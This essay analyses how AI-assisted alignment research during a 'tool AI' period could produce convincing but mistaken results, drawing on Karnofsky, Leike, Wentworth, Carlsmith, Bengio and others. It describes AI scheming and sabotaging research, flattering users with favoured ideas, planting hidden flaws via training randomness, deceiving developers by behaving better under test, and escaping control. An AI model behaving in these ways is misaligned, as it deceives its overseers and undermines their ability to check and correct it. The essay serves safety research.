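# Convincing but mistaken AI-assisted alignment research during a period of tool AI

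## What a tool period is and how mistaken research could spoil it

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Those systems cause most of the worry, because nobody yet has a dependable way to confirm in advance that one will behave well. One proposal for gaining time is a tool period, in which people put off building AI agents and use capable AI mainly as tool AI. AI agents are systems that plan and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Tool AI answers, predicts or drafts on request and does not pursue goals of its own in the world.

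Researchers would spend part of such a period using the tools to help with alignment research. That is much of the proposal's appeal, but it is also one way the proposal could fail without any person or AI intending harm. A tool can produce a convincing error, which is an alignment result that is wrong but passes the checks people apply to it. People may then build a more dangerous system because they wrongly believe they have solved an alignment problem.

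### Tools and agents

The best-known early case for AI as a tool comes from Holden Karnofsky, who in 2012 was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why he did not recommend the institute to donors. The institute was a non-profit that worked on the theory of "Friendly" AI, roughly AI whose goals are in harmony with what humans want. One of his complaints was that it seemed to assume any very advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which has no goal of getting the user anywhere. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and a user who dislikes that route can change the settings and look at another.

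Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their instructions. Both can begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, explaining what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions would also score well on P. He argued that programmers can make software summarise instead of execute wherever the two steps can be separated, as they can in most modern software.

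He thought a very capable AI running in this way might help so much with Friendly AI that the earlier theoretical work would become irrelevant. People could inspect its reasoning and safely test a proposed goal before putting it into an agent. This is already the plan of a tool period, though he didn't call it that.

Karnofsky allowed that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery. A wrong answer can still do damage without being a trick. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader pointed out that driving directions are a forgiving case. Directions from a very capable system might be "big and complicated plans for something important", which people would follow without really understanding why. The reader expected most of the benefit of such a system to come from plans like these.

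The same post contains a good description of the failure, in a passage criticising the institute's approach. Karnofsky imagined a team with a formal argument that its AI was Friendly, which the team believed was airtight and which 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if the team switched the system on. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure, and it is best read as a strong hunch. He quoted Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, who feared that someone would prove a design safe and that the proof, or the definition of "safety" inside it, would then turn out to be wrong. Dai added that this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of practice. Karnofsky's explanation was that complex plans usually fail when they lack feedback loops. Tools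 were meant to supply that feedback through experiments, but it is much less clear how much they supply when they also suggest the theory and design the experiments.

Some people doubt that AI would remain at the tool stage. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools tend to turn into agents. He traces the idea of tool AI to Karnofsky's 2011 exchange with the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, a system administrator described the same shift in everyday office work, where people first write a program that answers a question and then, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

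As of late 2026, the pure tool period is partly hypothetical, since laboratories already use agents for much of their research. Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) that, by Anthropic's own count, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The figure covers all AI research and development at the company, not just alignment.

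### Handing the research to AI

The plan of having AI do alignment research took its best-known form in March 2022, ten years after Karnofsky's post, when Jan Leike used his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, to propose a "minimal viable product" for alignment. Start-ups use the term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, suspected that people might not be able to find a once-and-for-all solution without help. His smaller goal was to build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, which would then help to align more capable systems.

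Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. The field was also short of people rather than ideas, so a laboratory that automated the work could use computing power to make progress. The system's own alignment could be imperfect. It would not need the open internet or any contact with the real world, and it could even withhold some of what it knew as long as it was sometimes helpful. One starting point he listed, a language model trained on alignment writing that could discuss the subject and generate ideas, is close to tool AI.

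Leike worried that, under his own plan, a system able to speed up alignment research might be very close to one that speeds up general AI progress even more. He was less worried about evaluation, because he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with a good one. He wondered what the best of a million ideas sampled from a future model would look like. He also said that if people could not evaluate alignment proposals even with AI assistance, this would hold up proposals from human researchers too.

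In this last point, poor evaluation stops people from adopting any proposal, because they cannot tell which is good. But when a proposal contains a convincing error, people adopt it because they cannot see what is wrong with it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A minimal viable product for alignment* made a similar objection, saying the main problem with outsourcing the research was that the process would optimise for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer.

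OpenAI took up the plan on a large scale in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast episode, describes the team that Leike led with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years by first building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and then using it on the rest of the problem. A human-level researcher is more naturally an agent than a tool, so the plan had by then moved some way from using a model that discusses ideas on request.

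The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives what is probably the most careful argument for this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith argues that building an AI that does alignment research as well as top human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the research AI, and they would then have its help. That help may let them succeed even if they couldn't have done so alone. Carlsmith also expects this approach to be faster, which matters if AI capabilities are improving quickly and human researchers remain few and slow.

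*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the same facts and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a company planning to have AI align later AI systems is conceding that it does not expect to solve the problem itself, and is relying on an untried technique for a problem of unknown difficulty. This does not refute Carlsmith's argument, which only compares two routes. But the trouble starts because, as the essay rightly points out, the company is asking AI to solve a problem it does not expect to solve itself.

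### How a wrong answer leads to a dangerous system

The failure is a chain of five steps:

1. People ask a tool for help with a problem they cannot solve.
2. The tool returns a plausible answer.
3. The answer is wrong.
4. The checks pass it.
5. Developers build a stronger system in reliance on it.

A tool can mislead a laboratory without having any motive to do so. Suppose a laboratory wants to detect when a model asserts something that its internal workings represent as false. It asks a tool, which proposes a detector that reads the model's internal activity. The detector actually picks up awkward phrasing, which happens to accompany false statements in the laboratory's test examples. Reviewers try it on new examples from the same collection, and it scores well. The laboratory then trains a more capable model whose false statements are fluent, runs the detector, finds nothing and releases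 the model.

The harm requires all five steps, so stopping any one of them prevents it. Researchers can keep to questions where they would recognise a bad answer. Toolmakers can reduce errors, or at least make them easier to notice, since an obviously poor answer does no damage of this kind. Reviewers can improve the checks. A laboratory can decline to build the stronger system, or refuse to let that system's safety depend on the result.

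The links do affect one another, though. Suppose, for illustration, that a check passes every correct answer and one in five mistaken ones. On a fairly easy problem, the tool gives 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong. The check passes 6 of the wrong answers and all 70 right ones, so about 8 per cent of what people accept is mistaken. On a hard problem, 80 of the 100 answers are wrong. The same check passes 16 wrong answers and all 20 right ones, so 44 per cent of what people accept is mistaken, even though the check is no worse. The hard problems are also the ones people most want help with. In practice the check would probably get worse on them too, because many alignment questions are fuzzy tasks, without clear criteria of success.

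### Failures that people know about and failures that they do not

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have given the most direct account of where this chain fits among the other things that could go wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents works with people on aligning the next. The programme's product is an overall safety assessment, a combined judgement of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. They describe three ways for it to fail:

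- **No solution is found.** People and AI together do not work out how to align the next system, and they know that they have not.
- **Sabotage.** The AI doing the research is scheming, which means that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and it undermines the work.
- **Undetected errors.** The research and the assessment look compelling but contain critical mistakes, and people are wrongly confident that they have succeeded.

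When researchers know they haven't found a solution, they can decide what to do next with an accurate understanding of their situation. They can halt, keep the existing restrictions, or spend longer on the problem. The failed attempt may even be useful. Carlsmith notes that automated research that falls well short of a solution can still produce evidence of danger, and so help motivate a response. A company that fears its rivals may continue despite knowing the risk, but its staff, a regulator or the public would at least have a warning they could act on.

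When errors go undetected, people have no warning that the alignment problem is still unsolved. The next system may be just as unaligned as it would have been had the errors been found, but people believe it is safe and act on that belief. Even a cautious laboratory with a strict rule against releasing unsafe systems would release this one while following its rule. Ordinary caution means being willing to stop when the evidence looks bad, so it doesn't protect against errors that make the evidence look good.

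Bowkis and colleagues write about agents, and not all of their analysis applies to a tool period. In theory, sabotage is no longer a risk, because tool AI has no hidden objective to serve. This is the main reason to want a tool period. The other two failures can occur even if the AI has no goals, so they remain, and undetected errors are the worse of the two. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, ranks this sort of failure above scheming even for systems that might scheme.

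In most sciences, people can tolerate undetected errors because later experiments or the behaviour of real systems reveal them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks a safe version of this process because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a laboratory to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake. A tool period helps because, until someone builds the stronger system, a mistaken result does little harm beyond wasted time, and researchers can keep looking for the flaw. But they may also accept the result and use it as the starting point for their next question to the tool, so a good deal of later work may depend on the same mistake by the time they consider ending the period.

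## What remains of the risk when the assistant has no goals of its own

An AI without goals has no reason to sabotage research, whether by planting a flaw in a safety method or by withholding a good idea that would make future systems easier to control. Its errors should also be somewhat easier to find. A saboteur can study the reviewers, put the flaw where they are least likely to look, and adapt when they change their checks, whereas an ordinary error doesn't change in response to the checks. For example, the lie detector that responds to awkward phrasing instead of falsehood fails as soon as somebody tests it on fluent falsehoods. A saboteur who expected that test could have designed a detector that passes it and fails somewhere else.

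At least four sources of error remain, however:

- Language models learn from human writing, which includes a lot of flawed research. Asked for an alignment proposal, a model may produce the sort of proposal people usually write, and nobody has yet written one that they can show will work for very capable systems.
- A model may favour whatever idea its user seems to like. This takes no plan on the model's part, only training that rewards answers people approve of.
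- An argument can sound right without being right, and the first kind is often easier to come up with.
- The question may be a bad one. A researcher asks whether a detector separates true from false statements in a particular collection, gets a correct "yes", and wrongly concludes that the detector will work on a stronger model. Here the tool has made no mistake at all.

### "Slop, not scheming"

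John Wentworth argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025) that unintended errors of this kind are the main danger. Control research develops safety measures that should hold even when an AI deliberately tries to get around them, so it addresses much the same risk that a tool period would remove. If Wentworth is right that this risk is a small part of the total, a tool period would leave most of the danger in place.

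He starts from a deliberately simple picture with two stages. The first is early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as a person and very useful for research. The second is superintelligence, which he expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people first solve some hard technical problems that nobody currently knows how to solve. In this picture early AI mostly doesn't kill people itself. It is supposed to help solve the problems of the later stage, and the main way it can fail is by not solving them.

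Wentworth then imagines laboratories continuing much as they do now. One of them notices that its AI speeds up research, and its alignment team sets the AI to work on aligning superintelligence. The AI produces slop, his word for output that looks fine at first glance but does not solve the problem. The team can't test the work on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and its experience with current models is a poor guide. The team decides that the problem is solved. The laboratory then implements the non-solution and lets the AI improve itself further, and by the time anyone notices the mistake, it is too late.

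He illustrates slop with a screenshot of AI-generated "baby peacocks", small birds with fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like this, but someone who has never seen one can't tell from the pictures. Catching the mistake requires someone to look at a real chick, and nobody will be able to observe a superintelligence before they need to have aligned it.

Wentworth lists seven variants of the story. In three of them the quality of the AI's work hardly matters: the laboratory never asks its alignment team to work on superintelligence, its leaders only want the team to make the project look safe, or a large organisation implements a simplified version of the team's solution that doesn't work. In a fourth, the AI flatters the team with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will succeed, and the team believes them.

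In the fifth variant, a researcher asks the AI, as a precaution, to criticise its own proposal or prove that it will work. Wentworth objects that arguments which satisfy these particular researchers are much easier to find than real solutions, so a search finds them first. Self-criticism helps only if it catches flaws that the reviewers would have missed.

In the sixth variant, someone probes the AI and concludes that it isn't scheming, but that finding doesn't show that its answers are right. In the last, a researcher designs a test to distinguish real solutions from slop, but the test measures something else.

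One commenter objected that the first three variants are leadership failures, which no technical research could fix, and that the other four would defeat any approach to safety. Wentworth replied that technical understanding also helps organisations. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, managers, regulators and middling researchers can rely on what the field has established. A tool period would not prevent the leadership failures, though it might give such understanding more time to develop.

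Another commenter asked whether people would learn to trust an AI that had already made testable breakthroughs in physics or biology. Wentworth expects the same AI to produce good work in those fields and slop in alignment, since success on problems with checkable answers need not carry over to problems without them. An impressive record in other fields could make things worse by encouraging people to believe the alignment results.

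### How much of the danger is scheming?

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI control research organisation Redwood Research, commented on *The Case Against AI Control Research*. He called the post a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but did not think it showed that control should get less than, say, 20 per cent of safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was robustly good, and that sceptics bore some of the burden of proof. He admitted that he had not justified a numerical estimate in detail, partly because this would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop.

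Eight months later Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither gave a detailed argument in the exchange. Wentworth notes that many researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 2 and 20 per cent because that is roughly how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully. He finds that range sensible for scheming but thinks most of the danger comes from other problems.

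A commenter put invented numbers into a two-stage picture of AI risk, and they are useful for thinking about a tool period. In this example, early AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and superintelligence has a 99 per cent chance. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. The commenter assumed that spending a billion dollars on either stage would roughly double the odds of surviving it. Spending it on control cuts the first risk to 5 per cent and raises the overall chance of survival to 0.95 per cent. Spending it on alignment cuts the second risk to 98 per cent and raises the overall chance to 1.8 per cent.

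The commenter may be right to conclude that both were well worth the money, but on these numbers the gain from alignment is 18 times as large, which tends to support Wentworth's ranking. A tool period that eliminated the first risk and changed nothing else would raise the overall chance of a good outcome from 0.9 per cent to only 1 per cent. Nearly all its value would have to come from the alignment research that people did in the meantime, and convincing errors would spoil that research.

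The result depends heavily on how dangerous the second stage is. If that risk were 20 per cent instead of 99, eliminating the first-stage risk would raise the overall chance of avoiding both from 72 to 80 per cent, a large gain even if the research achieved nothing. So people who expect superintelligence to be fairly easy to align have good reason to value a tool period for preventing sabotage alone. Those who share Wentworth's pessimism would gain little from a tool period unless it also produced correct research.

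### Less sloppy AI, or a problem that is too hard

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher with a background in mathematical theories of reasoning, found Wentworth's story plausible. In February 2025 he argued in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that if slop is the main danger, people who worry about safety should help make AI reason better, even though this will probably speed up AI in general.

Demski had been trying to use language models in his own research. They discussed well-established mathematics fluently, but when he asked for a proof of something new, he would get an argument that looked plausible and, on close reading, assumed what it was supposed to prove. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs briefly fooled him. With OpenAI's o1, he needed longer to find the flaws. Both models are long out of date, and one researcher's impressions of them are weak evidence about what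 current models can do, but they show how a model can become harder to check as it improves.

He was also puzzled by the kind of mistake. If a model were just imitating mathematicians, he would have expected it to produce mostly valid steps, perhaps with a few accidental slips, and then fail to reach the conclusion. Instead, he got clever arguments that reached the conclusion by cheating, and he wasn't sure why. Whatever the reason, a tendency to give the answer the user wants doesn't require a hidden objective, so it could affect a tool as well.

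Demski proposed working on what he called coherence, which has four parts. An AI's grasp of human values should influence everything it does, including tasks such as programming that seem unrelated to morality. It should be able to use what it knows in one context in others. It should prefer valid reasoning to reaching a particular answer, and correct its mistakes instead of defending them. It should also recognise the limits of its knowledge. The last three would be useful in any research tool, but the first matters more for an AI that acts. As a possible guide he suggested logical induction, a mathematical theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to statements nobody has yet proved or disproved.

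Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, replied that the root trouble is that alignment is hard. Building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, partly because people can build the latter by trial and error. So they will be able to build a superintelligence before they know how to align it, with or without help from AI. Byrnes thought it made little difference whether the assistants failed by producing slop or by answering "I don't know", because someone would build superintelligence anyway. He added that people can fool themselves without AI, citing the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who in Byrnes's view already wrongly believes that he has solved alignment.

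In comments the Alignment Forum collects under *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, Byrnes continued the argument, saying he sees no difference between AI that produces slop and AI that is weak. On that view, Demski's proposal amounts to making AI much more powerful now so that it can solve the alignment problem. One of Demski's defenders suggested that the right work might bring abilities useful for safety forward by three days for each day it brings dangerous ones forward. Byrnes put the ratio at one to one, because he thinks the main ability AI still needs to reach superintelligence is understanding complex subjects correctly, which is basically what less sloppy AI would have.

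He also asked why an AI that produces slop about safety would be any good at improving itself. Demski answered that people can quickly test the immediate effects of a proposed improvement and throw away the failures, while the long-term effects are much harder to check. He compared an AI's abilities to ground that ends in a cliff. Because the AI does very well on tasks people can easily test, they assume it does well on others too and don't notice when they have gone over the edge. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic after a few simple examples, then lose nearly all enthusiasm over several hours. Demski expects the good impression made by better tools to last for months or years.

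He partly conceded the point about an AI answering "I don't know". He said his position depends partly on that answer being much better than convincing slop. He agreed that if the leading laboratories would continue even when their own AI doubted that it was safe, sharing almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

Whether Byrnes is right about this depends on why a tool period ends. If it ends on a fixed date, or when a rival loses patience, then an honest "I don't know" and a convincing error have much the same result. But if people have agreed to hold agents back until they have a solution, a convincing error ends a period that "I don't know" would have prolonged, so Demski's distinction matters a great deal. Better tools would still do some of the harm that worries Byrnes, since a tool that reasons better is also a better starting point for an agent.

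### Predicting research that nobody has written

The simplest candidate for a tool without goals is a language model that only predicts text. A researcher could give it the title page of an alignment paper dated 2035 and have it fill in the rest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines such plans, in which people describe a situation to the model and use its prediction of what someone there would write.

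A prediction of a paper's contents can be accurate even when the paper is wrong. If researchers in 2035 are likely to believe a mistaken theory, a very good predictor of their papers will reproduce the theory and the arguments that persuaded them. Improving the predictor makes the reproduction more faithful but does not correct the theory.

Hubinger and colleagues worried mainly that the imagined paper a model is asked to predict might have an AI author. This becomes more likely the further in the future the paper is set and the more impressive it is. If that AI were hostile, an accurate prediction of its paper would include whatever it had written to mislead readers, so a tool with no goals could still give its users sabotaged research. Asking for work that human researchers might write in the near future lowers this risk, but also limits how far beyond current research the answer is likely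 to go.

Ordinary mediocrity is a problem too. In the comments under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, someone argued that an AI as good at alignment research as a human expert would know when it was producing slop. Wentworth disagreed. A very strong language model might write what the expert would write in response to one prompt, and what a much less competent person would write in response to another. Predicting the less competent person's text doesn't require working out what the expert would have said. Researchers can ask for expert work, but if the experts are mistaken, they will get the experts' mistake. Wentworth pointed out that rephrasing the question doesn't help much in that case, since the model will tend to repeat the same wrong answer.

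### An AI built to explain

The most ambitious attempt to avoid these problems comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and his colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a Scientist AI, which would explain the world from observations instead of acting in it to imitate or please people. A world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would use them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to speed up scientific research, including research on AI safety.

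The answers would come with probabilities. In the ideal case the system considers every theory that could explain the data and weights each one by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over all the theories. Suppose the system has two theories about the lie detector. On the first, with probability 0.6, the detector picks up falsehood and would have a 90 per cent chance of working on a stronger model. On the second, with probability 0.4, it picks up awkward phrasing and would have a 10 per cent chance. The overall chance that it would work is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58 per cent. Most people wouldn't rely on the detector after seeing that figure. They would also see that the next step is to test it on fluent falsehoods to find out which theory is right.

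This design deals with several of the errors that an absence of goals leaves. Its training doesn't reward agreement, so the system doesn't favour the user's preferred idea. It also doesn't have to accept what people write as true. If a thousand papers make the same claim, the system treats that as an observation to explain, and one possible explanation is that their authors shared a mistake. This makes the design much better for alignment research than a model that predicts what the next such paper would say.

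The probabilities still have to be trustworthy. A system is calibrated if the claims to which it gives 90 per cent turn out true 90 per cent of the time, and people can check this only for claims whose answers they learn. If a system gives 90 per cent to each of 1,000 claims, experiments might settle 900 of them and show that 810 are true, which is perfect calibration. If the other 100 are about how a superintelligence would behave, the system's record will look the same whether 90 of them are true or only 30.

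If a Scientist AI does well on questions people can check, that should still be some evidence that its other answers are right. It would be better evidence than the same record from a model trained for approval, because a Scientist AI would use the same procedure for every question. Training for approval could lead a model to behave differently on questions people can't check, where a pleasing answer is rewarded as much as a correct one. Researchers could also make the checks harder, for example by giving the system only results from older models and having it predict what happened with newer ones.

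The procedure can still go wrong in ways that such checks miss. If the world model never generates the theory about awkward phrasing, the probability for the lie detector comes out at 90 per cent instead of 58, and nothing in the answer shows that a theory is missing. People are least able to supply a missing theory, or to notice that it is missing, when it concerns systems unlike any that exist. A tool period does not make this easier, because holding back stronger agents also delays the observations that would reveal the gap.

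Even a complete set of theories would not remove the risk of posing the question badly. Someone has to decide what "safe" means before the system can estimate the probability that a design is safe. If the definition leaves out a way for the design to cause harm, the design can still be dangerous even if the estimate is perfectly calibrated.

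## Whether checking a result is easier than producing it

Even with a perfectly calibrated tool, people have to decide which of its answers to build on. Supporters of automated alignment research usually think people can do this, because they expect checking research to be easier than producing it. If they are right, people can throw away the bad ideas and use good ones they would never have had themselves. Otherwise, a period of tool AI will leave people with a great deal of research and no way to tell which of it is good.

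### The case for optimism

Jan Leike lists "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of his five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He argues that spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play well themselves, and that buyers can compare two smartphones they couldn't build. Employers also judge their employees' work in much less time than the work takes, and if they couldn't, promotions and firings would be more or less random.

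His most relevant evidence is about academic research. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviewers can judge it in three hours each, or 12 in total. Yet in an experiment at the conference, separate committees agreed 77 per cent of the time on whether to accept a paper.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same papers. Two committees can also agree and be wrong if they share a blind spot. Leike claimed only that the experiment supports his view for the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts, and left open whether such papers advance knowledge.

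Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, said in 2022 that checking is far easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. It is much easier for physicists to confirm that quantum mechanics explains their observations than it would have been for them to invent the theory. An average theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and alignment, though he accepted that the evidence there is less objective and that other people have different intuitions.

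However, several of his examples depend on more than reading the work. He said that software is easier to check than to write if the reviewer can use it, get clear explanations and see good tests. A machine-learning paper typically doesn't contain enough data for reviewers to judge it, so they may need replications or access to the code.

Leike also listed exceptions. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Few people can test a nutritional supplement without laboratory equipment, and many supplements on the market are low quality. A malicious AI could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know about this method would miss the flaw.

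Malice should matter less in a tool period, but another of Leike's doubts matters just as much. He wasn't sure how much easier checking is than producing a result when there is no feedback from the real world. If reviewers are afraid to run a piece of code because of what it might do, they may find it easier to rewrite the code than to find a flaw in it. Alignment researchers are in much the same position when a tool proposes a way to control a system that would be dangerous to build.

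### Problems that come with a check

Leike draws mathematical support from NP, which is roughly the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. In one standard example, the task is to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. With 50 variables there are 2^50 possible settings, or about a million billion, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP have no quick method of solution, which would make checking a solution to those problems easier than finding one.

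John Wentworth argued in 2022 that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. He thinks people have the opposite intuition because they are thinking about NP, a point that came up again in the discussion of his later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. A problem is in NP only if a quick and correct check exists. Because these problems are selected for being easy to check, they reveal little about problems where nobody has a correct check.

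His counterexample was a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can write one in a single line, but checking whether an arbitrary program halts can be extremely hard. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly decide this for every possible program.

A commenter objected that people who want to align an AI only need to check one plan or one neural network, not find a procedure that works for every possible system. This is a good objection, and it suggests how researchers can protect themselves. A programmer can write a program so that it obviously halts, for instance with a loop that counts down from ten and then stops. Likewise, researchers can ask a tool for answers in a form they know how to check, with formal proof as the extreme case. But for many questions about alignment, no such form exists yet.

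Another commenter illustrated this with the example of buying a refrigerator. A buyer with a formula that correctly scored any refrigerator could score every model on sale and take the best. The choice is hard because the buyer has no such formula, and alignment researchers have no formula for "safe" either.

Solutions to problems in NP are easy to check, but it may be hard to check that no solution exists. Someone can show that a logical formula has a solution by writing the solution down, but nobody knows a way of always giving a short proof that a formula has none. Claims about research are similar. If a tool points to a flaw in a paper, people can usually look and see whether the flaw is there, but if it reports that the paper has no flaws, they have nothing in particular to look at. Claims that an AI system is safe are hard to check in the same way, because they are mostly claims that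 something is absent.

Checkers also need to know what to look for. In many fields, most of the work is figuring out which questions to ask, and people who can't do that can't recognise good answers either. A customer testing a new program may be satisfied because it does what they asked, without realising they should also have asked whether another programmer could understand and modify it.

Cryptography shows how much knowledge a seemingly easy check can depend on. Christiano's side of the argument can easily defend the claim that recognising a good cipher takes less work than inventing one. But a sceptic guessed that designing AES, a very widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth as much work as discovering the kinds of attack that any cipher must withstand, and pointed out that people still can't prove AES secure. If the same is true of alignment, a reviewer can judge a result in 12 hours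 only after the field has spent decades working out what to check.

Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment* tried to quantify the pessimistic case. One imagined 2^200 possible texts that a human reviewer would consider promising alignment proposals, of which 2^100 would work. A promising text chosen at random would then have a 1 in 2^100 chance of working. The commenter guessed that five years of scrutiny by Christiano might cut the promising texts to 2^150, but only 1 in 2^50 of those would work.

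These numbers are invented, and no research tool picks texts at random. The same calculation would also seem to count against human researchers, since most of the convincing texts a person could write are wrong. One reply was that people can follow their own reasoning, which gives them grounds for trusting a proposal besides how it looks. The calculation is therefore best read as a warning against judging tools by appearances alone. Carlsmith recommends examining the process that produced a piece of research as well as the research itself.

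### Only one try at the real test

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. In his view, set out in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), they lack the century of trial and error needed to find those ideas.

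A real alignment textbook would be valuable because people would have already tried the ideas in it and discarded those that failed. A capable tool could write something that looks a lot like that textbook, and some of its ideas might be right. But no one would have tested them, so readers would have to work out for themselves which ideas were right.

Like Wentworth, Yudkowsky stresses that researchers can't sort good alignment methods from bad ones by trying each on a superintelligence, since a failure could kill everyone. People can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he expects some problems to appear only in dangerous ones. He thinks one problem will be an AI that deliberately deceives its developers by behaving better than it otherwise would. If we guess, for want of better information, that this problem falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear, then about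 half of them will appear only after it does. In that case, a method could pass every available test and still fail later.

Researchers could try to study the late problems sooner by deliberately creating them in weaker models. Yudkowsky says this would be enough only if they predicted all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on the stronger system. A tool AI could help with all of this, though people would again have to judge whether its list of problems was complete.

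He also believes that no AI output is both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano thought this was probably wrong and certainly overconfident, because checking works well in ordinary research.

The disagreement is partly about whether checking a result has to be easy or only easier than producing it. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes checking solutions is generally easy in some sense, not just easier than producing them. Some readers disputed this account of Christiano's view, but the distinction is still important because a reviewer may find flaws with a hundredth of the effort it took to write a proposal and still miss the one that matters.

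Leike argues that checking a result is easier than producing it in most fields, infers that this is also true in alignment research, and concludes that people can get useful research from AI by concentrating on checking it. Wentworth rejects the general claim and thinks alignment is an especially bad case. Yudkowsky could accept that checking is easier, even in alignment research, and still deny that people can safely rely on research that passes the check. A tool period would give people longer to check but wouldn't give them a second try. Yudkowsky thinks that having to succeed on the first try would be extremely dangerous by historical standards, even with unlimited time.

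### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

None of these people thinks that all research is equally easy to check. Bowkis and colleagues, building on an idea of Leike's, distinguish tasks by how well people can judge the answers:

- **Crisp tasks** have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Writing code that runs a specified experiment is a crisp task, and so is raising a lie detector's score on a fixed collection of statements.
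- **Fuzzy tasks** have no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answers. An example is deciding what the results of an alignment paper imply.
- **Hard-to-supervise tasks** are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, not merely uncertain. Estimating how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a much more capable one is probably in this group.

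Fuzziness alone isn't much of a problem. People recognise pictures of buses very well, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show a bus. And if reviewers are merely uncertain, adding more of them helps. If five reviewers each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging a result, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 16 per cent of the time, and more reviewers would lower that further. But if all five rely on the same false assumption, the majority will be wrong whenever that assumption matters, and adding reviewers who share it won't help.

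Whole fields can share a false assumption. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up this belief only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Reviewers in 1880 would have agreed that the aether existed, but their agreement would have been very little evidence that it did. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because they could keep making predictions and testing them.

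Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than research into making AI more capable. Developers can measure how well a model programs by giving it programming problems and counting how many it solves. But they can't give a model the chance to do something terrible to find out whether it would, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the substitutes reveal.

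Tasks that look well defined can also require a lot of judgement. A tool may write flawless code for a test of bad behaviour, but someone still has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to put the model in, and how to interpret an ambiguous response. If the tool makes these choices while drafting the code, reviewers may check that the code runs but not realise that the choices need checking too.

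### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

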